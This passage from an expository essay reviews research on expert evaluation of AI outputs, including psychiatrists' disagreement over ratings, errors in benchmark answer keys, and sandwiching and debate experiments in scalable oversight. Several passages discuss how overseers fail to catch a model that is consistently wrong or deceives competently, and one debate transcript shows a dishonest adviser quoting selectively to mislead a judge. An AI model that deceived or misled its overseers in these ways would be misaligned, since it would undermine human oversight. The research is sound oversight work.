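Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist and concluded that the disagreement came from different clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold reply could make the user close the chat and never try again. Psychiatrist C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, information a chatbot doesn't have.

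The experts disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explains its limits and when to seek professional help. Expert C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave an average score of 3.8.

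Jafari and colleagues doubt that further calibration would have helped, because one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible position. But the wording of the scale may explain part of this gap. A 4 requires a "clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A response that sends the user to a doctor and doesn't overstep, but has no disclaimer, fits neither description. C apparently gave more weight to the missing disclaimer and A to the referral. If the scale had separate items for the disclaimer and the referral, the psychiatrists might have agreed on what each response contained and differed only on how much it mattered.

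The ratings for harm also fit the explanation less well than the paper suggests. C gave the highest scores on both harm factors (4.73 and 4.78), and Jafari and colleagues took this to mean that C saw more danger. But on the psychiatrists' scale, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C, though strict about disclaimers, thought the responses very safe. Scores this close to the top may also help explain the low ICCs for harm, because an ICC, like a correlation, falls when the responses differ little.

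### What an average of the ratings means

Suppose psychiatrist A rates a response 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C rates it 2. The average is 3, which on this scale means the response has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, although neither psychiatrist judged it that way.

When raters apply different standards, their average score mixes those standards and depends on whom the researchers happened to recruit. If a second psychiatrist like A had replaced C, the same chatbot responses would have scored better on boundaries.

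Recruiting more psychiatrists would make the average more stable. If r is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, reaching 0.75 would take eight psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries. Another panel of 32 from the same population would then give similar average scores, but the average might still match the views of few individual psychiatrists. A hospital could reasonably adopt the average as a policy, but should label it as a policy.

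Differences in strictness matter less for comparing chatbots. If every psychiatrist rates responses from all four models, one who always scores a point lower lowers every model's score equally. The ICC used here counts such differences as disagreement, so it understates how useful the ratings would be for ranking models. C's boundary ratings would still be of little use for ranking, since 92% of them were identical.

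Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof", and three raters can't show much more than that. The result shows that certified psychiatrists with the same scale and briefing can disagree this much. It can't show how common each outlook is in the profession, and rating more responses wouldn't change that, for the reason given earlier about small panels. It also can't show that outlook caused the differences, because only one psychiatrist held each outlook and they differed in other ways. A had four years' experience and treated children and adolescents, while B had 13 years' experience with adults. None of the psychiatrists rated a response twice, so nobody knows how consistent each one's ratings were.

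### Better agreement on empathy

Three experts in communication agreed much better in Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), despite only a brief introduction to the task. They rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own criteria, 21 criteria in all. Crowdworkers and language models rated the same conversations.

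Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than large disagreements. The median kappa across the criteria was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and that median rating. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but its results for the individual criteria support 0.33.) Three language models also agreed well with one another. Their median Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the experts.

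The comparison somewhat favors Gemini. The median of three experts' ratings is steadier than any one expert's, so it is easier to agree with. Gemini's instructions also explained the theory of empathic communication and included examples with the experts' scores. For three of the four datasets, the crowdworkers' ratings came from earlier studies, before these experts had scored anything.

The experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. Their median kappa was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether it tried to explore the other person's experiences and feelings, but only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of those feelings. Judges have to infer understanding, because a sympathetic phrase may show it or merely imitate it.

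Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 criteria, and they sometimes disagreed about the basic character of a reply. One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought it validated the person, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding instead, while no two experts contradicted each other in this way.

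The experts may not have been the best reference on every criterion, though. In one dataset, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies. On six of the nine criteria, the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs (a median kappa of 0.33) than the experts' ratings were (0.11). Several of these criteria concerned how far a reply would make the person feel understood or cared for, which that person is better placed to judge than a professor of communication. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers and the people who shared their problems may both have been generous raters, which would make their ratings look alike.

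Weighted kappa and the ICC are calculated similarly enough that the communication experts probably did agree more than the psychiatrists, for several possible reasons. One of the communication experts had trained with another, so they may have shared habits of judgement. The replies they judged came from ordinary people and probably varied more in quality than the chatbots' replies, which tends to raise agreement. Many of their criteria also concerned what a reply did, while the psychiatrists had to predict harm and decide what a chatbot ought to do.

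### Three causes of disagreement and their remedies

In one message from Jafari and colleagues' study, a man said he was drinking more, his hangovers were lasting longer and affecting his work, and his wife wanted him to cut back. Suppose a chatbot tells him to stop drinking today and see a doctor, and one psychiatrist rates this answer 2 while another rates it 5.

When two raters score the same answer to a health question differently, one may have carelessly missed its advice to see a doctor, or the instructions may have left it unclear whether to mark down a brusque tone. A researcher can check for these problems by showing raters some responses twice and asking them to mark the sentence that decided their score. Clearer scales, practice rounds and more time should reduce this kind of disagreement. Averaging scores also helps if the errors are random.

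The psychiatrists may instead have imagined different patients. Suddenly stopping drinking can be dangerous for someone who is physically dependent on alcohol but is sensible for many other drinkers, and the message doesn't say how much the man drinks. B told the interviewers, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Training the raters won't tell them how much he drinks, but the researcher could add that to the case, or have the psychiatrists rate the answer once for a dependent drinker and once for a moderate one. Some of what they need to know hasn't happened yet, such as whether the man goes to the doctor, and only a study that follows real users could provide that.

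Two psychiatrists considering the same patient may disagree about whether a chatbot should hand him over to a professional at once or keep him talking first. They differ in their professional values, and neither is mistaken. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their outlook before rating, and that researchers keep the ratings separate by outlook. A service that knows its users, such as a crisis line, could give more weight to psychiatrists whose outlook suits those users. Strong disagreement could also prompt the AI system to act more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person.

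It makes sense to rule out an unclear scale and incomplete patient histories before blaming values, because those problems are easier to fix. Jafari and colleagues have good interview evidence for a difference in values, but they didn't repeat the ratings with a clearer scale and fuller histories, so it is uncertain how much of the disagreement would have remained.

### Experts with a stake in the result

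Experts can also agree because they share an interest. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' creative-writing study, the experts had written the human excerpts. They never judged their own, but they were comparing their peers' writing with the output of a technology that may threaten their income.

The writers weren't told which excerpts came from an AI, but a judge who recognises AI prose by its clichés can still vote against it. The experts later preferred excerpts from fine-tuned AI, so their stake in the outcome didn't decide every verdict. They may have liked this prose better, or they may only have stopped recognising it as AI. Asking judges to guess the source after each verdict would help separate these explanations.

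More direct evidence of bias comes from medicine. Physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study marked AI answers down when they knew an AI had written them, but not significantly when they didn't know.

Researchers who act as their own experts have another kind of stake in the outcome. The three communication experts in Kumar and colleagues' study co-wrote the paper, and the graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study co-wrote theirs. This may be unavoidable when few people are qualified. When other experts are available, recruiting someone with no stake in the outcome is safer than trusting the researchers to be impartial.

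### Errors in expert answer keys

An answer key depends on the judgment of the people who wrote it, even if it seems more reliable than a panel's opinion. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Contributors could win $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Questions went to human reviewers only after several leading AI models had failed to answer them correctly.

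That filter tends to let through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked as having failed. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed about 13,000 of these questions. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and no model happened to give the same wrong answer, all 3,500 would pass and make up about 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers.

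The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but a question can be much narrower than a field. One sample question is about how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds, and few biologists could check the answer from memory. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, audited the biology and chemistry questions and found that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

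A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed from the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside specialists checked the questions, the team compared the answer keys with the answers of several AI models, and the team's own experts made the final decisions. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions needed corrections only to the written explanation, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers.

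The corrections to the questions and faulty answer keys raised the models' scores by roughly 8 to 12 points. GPT-5.2, for instance, rose from 33.4% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on questions where the auditors had changed the wording or the answer. The seven models with published scores kept the same order, apart from two that had been tied.

Alibaba tested its own models, and the auditors used AI answers to find suspect answer keys, which could have pulled some corrections towards the answers models tend to give. A specialist's background can also affect an answer, as in one of the corrections. The question was about a method in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it, and asked what share of the draft would be accepted if both were the same model. The original answer was less than all of it, because computer chips can produce slightly different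 numbers for the two. The auditors changed this to all of it, because the question was about the method and not the chips. An engineer who has watched real systems reject such drafts might still defend the original answer.

### Knowing a subject and judging an argument

An expert may also know a subject well but judge arguments about it poorly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises this possibility for debates between AI advisers. Irving and Askell accept that knowledge of a field can reduce bias, but point to evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, some amateurs consistently predicted world events better than many professionals did. Brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later.

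Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train people who are as good at judging debates as the best forecasters are at forecasting. They suggested that skill in weighing arguments might carry over between fields even when knowledge does not. For example, a psychiatrist's habit of noticing dodged questions might help in judging a dispute about planning law, although their knowledge of suicide risk would not. This was a proposal for research, and the analogy with forecasting is limited because forecasters don't face an opponent who is trying to mislead them. If Irving and Askell are right, a study that picks its judges by qualifications alone may miss some of the best ones.

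### More output than experts can read

Even unbiased experts who agree with one another have limited time. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each one, checking them all once would take more than 14,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. The work would also be hard to divide, because few mathematicians can follow a proof outside their own area.

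Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web. With a Lean proof, a mathematician no longer has to follow the whole argument, but still has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions mean what the manuscript claims, because a program can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. The check also doesn't show whether a result is new or important, so mathematicians still have to judge that.

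## Sandwiching: experiments that use non-experts on purpose

If nobody has time to check 722 mathematics manuscripts, people will have to supervise the system that wrote them without knowing which results are right. Scalable oversight methods, such as having a second AI look for flaws, are meant to make this possible. Researchers test these methods with lay judges, who stand in for specialists supervising a system that knows more than any specialist. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI laboratory has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production.

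### Cotra's proposal

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to run such tests on existing models. Her main example was medical advice from GPT-3. The model had been trained on so much writing about illness that it could probably advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit could, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra asked how people who couldn't give such good advice themselves could get GPT-3's best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

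Cotra suggested choosing a task on which the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people, hence "sandwiching". Researchers then look for a process that lets the less able group reproduce the judgements of the more able one. For example, software engineers might train a model to write short programs, and people who can't code would try to train one equally well. In another version, people who know only English, with at most a French dictionary, would try to match bilingual trainers of a translation model. She expected the less able group to need help, perhaps from models that explain technical terms, or from a scheme that splits a hard problem among many people.

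She was not interested in tasks like the board game Go, where a program can determine the winner and a model can learn without human judges. She also wanted a process that didn't rely on the researchers' knowledge of the subject, since such a process would fail in subjects nobody understands well enough.

### Three roles and two loops

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a protocol. The non-expert participants understand the task and do their best, but lack some knowledge or skill they would need to do it reliably or to supervise a model doing it. The model has most or all of that knowledge but doesn't reliably apply it as people want. The experts know enough to judge the result. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a little training on good examples,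 would make it perform well, and misaligned if it is capable but does badly when simply asked to do the task.

In the inner loop, the participants keep trying to get the model to perform well until they are convinced they have succeeded. They are not allowed to consult the experts or read anything the experts have written. Non-clinicians working on medical advice, for instance, could not open a textbook, but they could ask the model the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stayed the same. The experts then examine the model's behaviour and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the procedure until they can say whether methods of that type work and how badly they fail when they don't.

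Experts come in only at the end because the people overseeing a future system may have no experts to consult. They will have to decide for themselves when the system is good enough, and be right the first time. If the non-clinicians could check their progress with a doctor, the result would mostly reflect the doctor's knowledge. Some expert knowledge can still leak in through the outer loop, because after many rounds of expert verdicts, researchers may have tuned their method to the mistakes of one model in one subject. The method therefore also needs a trial in a subject they haven't used before.

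### Bowman and colleagues' experiment

Bowman and colleagues then ran a simpler experiment to test whether any existing tasks suited the design. They hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, five for each of two tasks. One used MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions, largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes for each question.

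The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Participants could ask it anything and could clear the conversation so that it would not defend an earlier mistake. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

| Percentage of questions right | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2 | 48.6 |
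| Vote of unaided people | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best setting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Vote of people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The votes gave more weight to people who were more confident. The model did best when it reasoned through each question 20 times and answered from the attempt that a second model, trained on human preferences, rated highest. Everyone in the analysis scored above 71% with the model's help, so they all beat the model's best setting.

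On the exam questions, participants learned to trust the model on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked it to define terms before asking for an answer, or asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the text.

They were less good at knowing when they were wrong. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the assisted group's combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. An overseer who approved every answer the group was sure of would have approved about 16 wrong ones.

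### Departures from the protocol

Bowman and colleagues relaxed Cotra's design in two ways. First, they kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but not retrain it. In Cotra's proposal, participants try to produce a model that performs well by itself. Bowman and colleagues argue that success under this restriction is nearly as good as success without it, because the answers participants obtain could later be used as training data.

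They also used answer keys in place of experts. This is cheap, but it limits the experiment to questions with one clear answer, and it leaves nobody to show how well an expert could have done with the same model. The expert figures in the table are weak substitutes. The 90% for MMLU is what the test's creators thought a committee of experts would score. The 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who answered without the time limit, and who needed no special training to do so. (The next section covers debate experiments, which also create non-experts by restricting access to a text.)

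The experiment also departed from the sandwiching protocol by showing participants the right answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. This seems to have done little for their scores, since their accuracy with the model improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the questions. But it meant they didn't have to decide when to trust a method that nobody had checked, which is the decision the inner loop is meant to test.

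### Participants who knew too much

The results in the table come from four of the five people on each task. The fifth MMLU participant scored 84% unaided, while the others averaged 57%, and the fifth QuALITY participant scored 89%, compared with 49% for the others. Both did better alone than the model did in its best setting. Bowman and colleagues could not completely rule out cheating, but they concluded from their other dealings with the two that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Luck is unlikely to explain the scores, because chance typically moves a score on 100 questions by only four or five points.

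Two of the ten participants recruited as non-experts already outperformed the model, so they could not show whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Leaving them out was reasonable, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it makes it harder to observe cases in which the model's assistance doesn't help. Participants also answered the unaided questions last, so the two could be excluded only after the main results were in. A stricter procedure would give recruits a separate unaided test first and announce the cut-off in advance.

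Asking about people's backgrounds is easier than testing them but may not work as well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, report two larger experiments with questions on medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. For the first, they had planned to recruit only people who declared no professional experience in medicine or law and no experience with Lojban, but they dropped the filter because too few people from the initial pool returned. In the second, 16 of the 116 participants reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law. Neither kind of experience significantly predicted how much probability people gave to the right answer, so the background questions would have been a poor guide to who needed excluding. Perhaps the experiment's questions were too narrow for general experience to help (a physiotherapist may know little about surgery), or perhaps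 most people followed the AI.

### Recchia and colleagues' two studies

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. For each question, they gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem and answered again. The model had earlier answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. In the instructions, the researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and taught them tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful.

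People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time with the model. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers, and that four-point difference is statistically significant. Bowman and colleagues' main finding, that people and the model together do better than either alone, did not hold here.

The published figures allow a rough count of the errors. The 192 people gave 768 final answers, and the model's direct answer was wrong in 192 of those cases. People reached the right answer in 72 of these cases, or 38%. Since they were right 71% of the time overall, they must also have given the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model had been right, which is more than the 72 where they corrected it.

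The participants were not responsible for all of these successes, because the model sometimes changed its answer during the conversation. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model produced an argument for the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

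Overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure for an overseer. On these numbers, people's judgement was worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which could easily be true in surgery. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. Their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher, but they did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong.

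For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers and gave them 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. One group also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The work cost about $89,000 before bonuses, at $17.50 a question.

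The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. For example, someone who confirms three true statements in a wrong answer may come to trust its conclusion too.

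Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This is consistent with the AI's answers pulling everyone towards 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. But the group was very small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random.

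### Sample size and depth

| | Bowman and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues, first study | Recchia and colleagues, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 4 per task | 192 | 106 |
| Questions each, with AI | 100 | 4 | 48 |
| Time per question | 5 minutes for stories | 7 minutes (median) | about 20 minutes |
| Form of help | Free conversation | Free conversation | Written answer, then web search |
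| People with AI | 75% and 77% | 71% | 73–74% |
| AI alone | 66% and 67% (best setting) | 75% | 75% |

Bowman and colleagues collected 400 answers per task with AI help, and Recchia and colleagues collected 768. By the effective-sample formula, with a within-judge correlation of 0.05, the 400 answers are equivalent to 67 from different people, and the 768 to 668. Recchia and colleagues' study is therefore a much better guide to what people in general would do.

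Its weakness is that each participant had only four questions, too few to learn a model's habits. Bowman and colleagues' participants had 100 questions and sent back pages of notes. Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the different results, though. Those participants barely improved as they went along, and the freelancers in the second study, who had 48 questions and far more time for each, still did no better than the AI. Even they each had only about 12 chances to catch a mistake, because GPT-4 answered the other questions correctly.

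### Knowledge that the model lacked

A simpler explanation is that Bowman and colleagues' participants knew things the model didn't. Recchia and colleagues obtained the original data and found that on MMLU, participants did better when they sent the model fewer messages. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human messages, and those that ended in a wrong one averaged 5.6. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The difference could be because harder questions lead to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

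It is easy to work out how well that strategy should do. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers, can tell which ones, and copies the model on the rest. If the model is right on a share m of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer, together they will be right on

k + (1 − k)m

Someone who knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options will score k + (1 − k)/4. The unaided score of 57.2% on MMLU therefore implies that k is about 0.43. If people use the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model is as accurate on those questions as it is overall (57.2%), the pair should score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 75.6%. The experiment found 75.4%.

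So close a match is partly luck. Questions that people find easy are often easy for models too, which would lower the prediction, while the model's best setting would raise it to 80%. Still, participants could have got the MMLU result without ever detecting an error in the model's reasoning. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, below the 77% that people achieved. There they had the story in front of them and could check a quotation against it, which is a real form of oversight. (The model's best setting would bring this prediction to 77% as well, so the evidence is slight.)

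The formula also explains why Recchia and colleagues found no such gain. The most this strategy can add to the model's own accuracy is k(1 − m), the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. This is about 18 points for MMLU. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people scored 55% on two-option questions, so k was only about 0.1 and the possible gain was 2.5 points. As models improve, 1 − m shrinks and the gain disappears, however much the participants know.

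*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) treats the same idea more generally, with a model in which the value of an AI's help depends partly on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. In the model, a perfect reasoner would never lose accuracy by consulting the AI, but people who weigh its evidence badly can, and a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. In the paper's data, assistance raised workers' accuracy by 21 points, although they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. With GPT-4o as the assistant, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the team.

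Experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI worked together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was stronger. When the human was stronger, teams beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was stronger, they fell short of it by 0.54. Sandwiching requires a model that is better than the participants, so an experiment has to show that the team beats the AI alone, not just that people do better with help than without it.

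Using more expert participants would not necessarily solve this. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), experienced tutors and non-tutors had an AI's advice when judging whether a tutor had praised a pupil correctly. The non-tutors followed the advice more consistently and gained more from it, while the experienced tutors often overruled the AI when it was right.

### Interactive oversight of software specifications

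All the experiments described so far asked people to check an answer after the AI had produced it. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried to help non-experts earlier, while they were still telling the AI what to build. A request for "a recipe-sharing platform" leaves hundreds of decisions open, and most people can't check the finished code.

Their system breaks the request into a tree of small topics, such as page design or business rules, and asks the user a few questions about each. The user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the system summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. A language model then writes a requirements document, which describes what the software should do. Zhou and colleagues scored each document by the share of the website's intended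 requirements it contained.

| Model writing the document | No interaction | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's abstract claims a 54% improvement and "expert-level" documents. The 54% is Gemini's gain over free conversation, which had worked worse for Gemini than no interaction. Compared with no interaction, the gain was 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and under 4% for Claude. No human experts wrote documents for comparison, and even in the best case, the documents left out a third of the requirements on average.

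The experiment also had hardly any human participants. In the main test of 37 cases, one language model played the non-expert and another scored the documents in place of the experts. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated user against 272 human answers. It agreed with the human consensus 68% of the time, while the human annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. To validate the scoring, they compared three language models, which agreed with one another on 87 to 90% of evaluations, but this doesn't show whether a software specialist would have agreed. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the scores rose as the interaction went on.

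Both the simulated and the real user worked from a full description of the website they were supposed to want. Actual beginners have no such description and may not know whether they want, say, a programming interface for other developers. So the study shows that small multiple-choice questions can draw out requirements a user already has. It offers less evidence about the main problem in sandwiching, which is how someone can recognise a mistake in a subject they don't understand.

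### When models pass the experts

Cotra's design needs experts who outperform the model, and on many tests they no longer do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models also outscore the specialists who took GPQA. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models alone averaged 0.492 on one biology test, against 0.325 for experts and 0.253 for novices helped by a model. On two other tests, the assisted novices beat the experts, 0.413 to 0.310 and 0.277 to 0.222.

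If experts are less accurate than the model, their verdicts can mislead the researchers. Suppose experts are right on 80% of two-option questions and a model on 90%, and the two make errors independently. If lay participants were scored against the experts' answers, one who copied the model would get 74%, one who was always right would get 80%, and only one who reproduced all the experts' mistakes would get 100%.

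An answer key avoids this problem as long as the key is sound. The people who wrote it may have had weeks to research the answer, or may have known it from their own work, so a key can be right even where most experts would fail. Experiments with multiple-choice questions can therefore continue for now. The problem is worse for the tasks Cotra cared about most, such as giving advice, because they have no key and an expert's opinion is the only reference.

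Some of those tasks still fit, such as judging the AI-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where the original researchers still knew more than the agents. Lay judges could assess such papers with AI help before those researchers gave their verdicts, though grading is so slow that the samples would be tiny. Experiments like Zhou and colleagues' can also keep working as models improve if they use real users, because the standard is what the user wants, and no model is a higher authority on that than the user.

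Cotra also considered what to do once a model is better than every human at a task. If the task is predicting share prices, researchers could wait a year and see which shares rose. They could also give experts and lay people the best available assistance and compare the models that each group trains. If the method works, the groups' own knowledge should no longer matter and the two models should behave alike. But the models might also behave alike because the assistants misled both groups in the same way, so the method could appear to work when it had failed.

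Researchers can also combine experts who each know part of the subject. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a method for multiple-choice questions that no single specialist can answer, but where a specialist may be able to rule out one option. Suppose there are four options and specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. They will rule out a wrong AI answer a third of the time and never rule out a right one, so the AI's error rate is three times the share of its answers that they rule out. If they rule out 10% of the answers, the AI is wrong on about 30%. The estimate is less precise than one from a full answer key, and it fails if specialists tend to rule out the obviously wrong option, which a good model would rarely choose. The method also doesn't show which of the remaining answers are wrong.

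## Debate experiments: creating a non-expert by withholding information

In a sandwiching experiment, the gap in knowledge depends on who is recruited, and some non-experts know more than the model while some experts know less than it. Most debate experiments avoid both problems by creating the gap deliberately, giving the advisers a text that the judge can't see.

Spending half an hour on an obscure short story makes someone an expert on it relative to anyone who hasn't, whatever their education. The same person can advise in one session and judge in the next, as long as the story changes. Bowman and colleagues' five-minute reading task withheld less information, since participants could still search the story. In Irving and Askell's game with the hidden photograph, each debater could reveal a single pixel to the judge, and those pixels were the only part of the debate guaranteed to be true.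 Quotations from the story serve the same purpose in the later experiments.

### One debate from question to verdict

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes the transcript of a debate about "The Cool War", a science-fiction story in which a Russian spy, Pashkov, has to swap places with an American colonel. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to Cuban agents. One adviser correctly argues that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the other argues that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. In each turn an adviser can write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlights genuine quotations and shows the judge where they appear in the story.

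The judge starts at 50–50. The honest adviser quotes a report that two Cubans arrested with a cache of arms claim "a fat little Russian" framed them. The dishonest adviser quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge overlooks the arms in the first quotation and moves to 70% for the wrong answer, but asks the honest adviser whether the Russian is Pashkov and asks the dishonest one to quote the whole conversation about the sale.

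The honest adviser replies by quoting Pashkov's answer when someone asks what size of hospital gown he needs: "Short and fat". The judge now leans 60–40 towards the right answer. In the last round, the honest adviser quotes a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice in a stolen car, having taken it from the Cubans earlier. The dishonest adviser finally quotes more of the conversation, including the moment when the invoice goes into Pashkov's pocket. The judge notes that the honest adviser's evidence comes later in the story and that the opponent hasn't contested it, and finishes at 99% for the right answer.

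The judge could check that the quoted words were in the story, what order they came in, and whether the other adviser disputed their meaning, but couldn't check either adviser's summary of the plot or know what both had left out. The obvious way to cheat is to quote selectively, and only an opponent who has read the same story can protect against it.

Michael and colleagues also ran the question as a consultancy, with one consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Over eleven turns, the judge asked for the opening and ending of the story, and even the evidence a dishonest consultant would use to support the other answer. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but never the invoice in the stolen car. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something, but still assigned the wrong answer a 60% probability. Michael and colleagues chose this example because debate succeeded and consultancy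 failed, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it works.

### Human judges and hidden stories

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, who served as both advisers and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team and six were members of the research team. They completed 413 sessions, some with GPT-4 as the adviser.

When the advisers were human, judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable score at about 92.5%, because some of the story questions had arguable answers. Hiding the story kept judges uncertain at the start, as intended, with initial confidence between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The difference between debate and consultancy only just reached significance (p = 0.04), in a test that treated every session as independent. Michael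 and colleagues added consultancy four months into data collection, so sessions before then were not randomly assigned to a format, but they report further checks that support the result.

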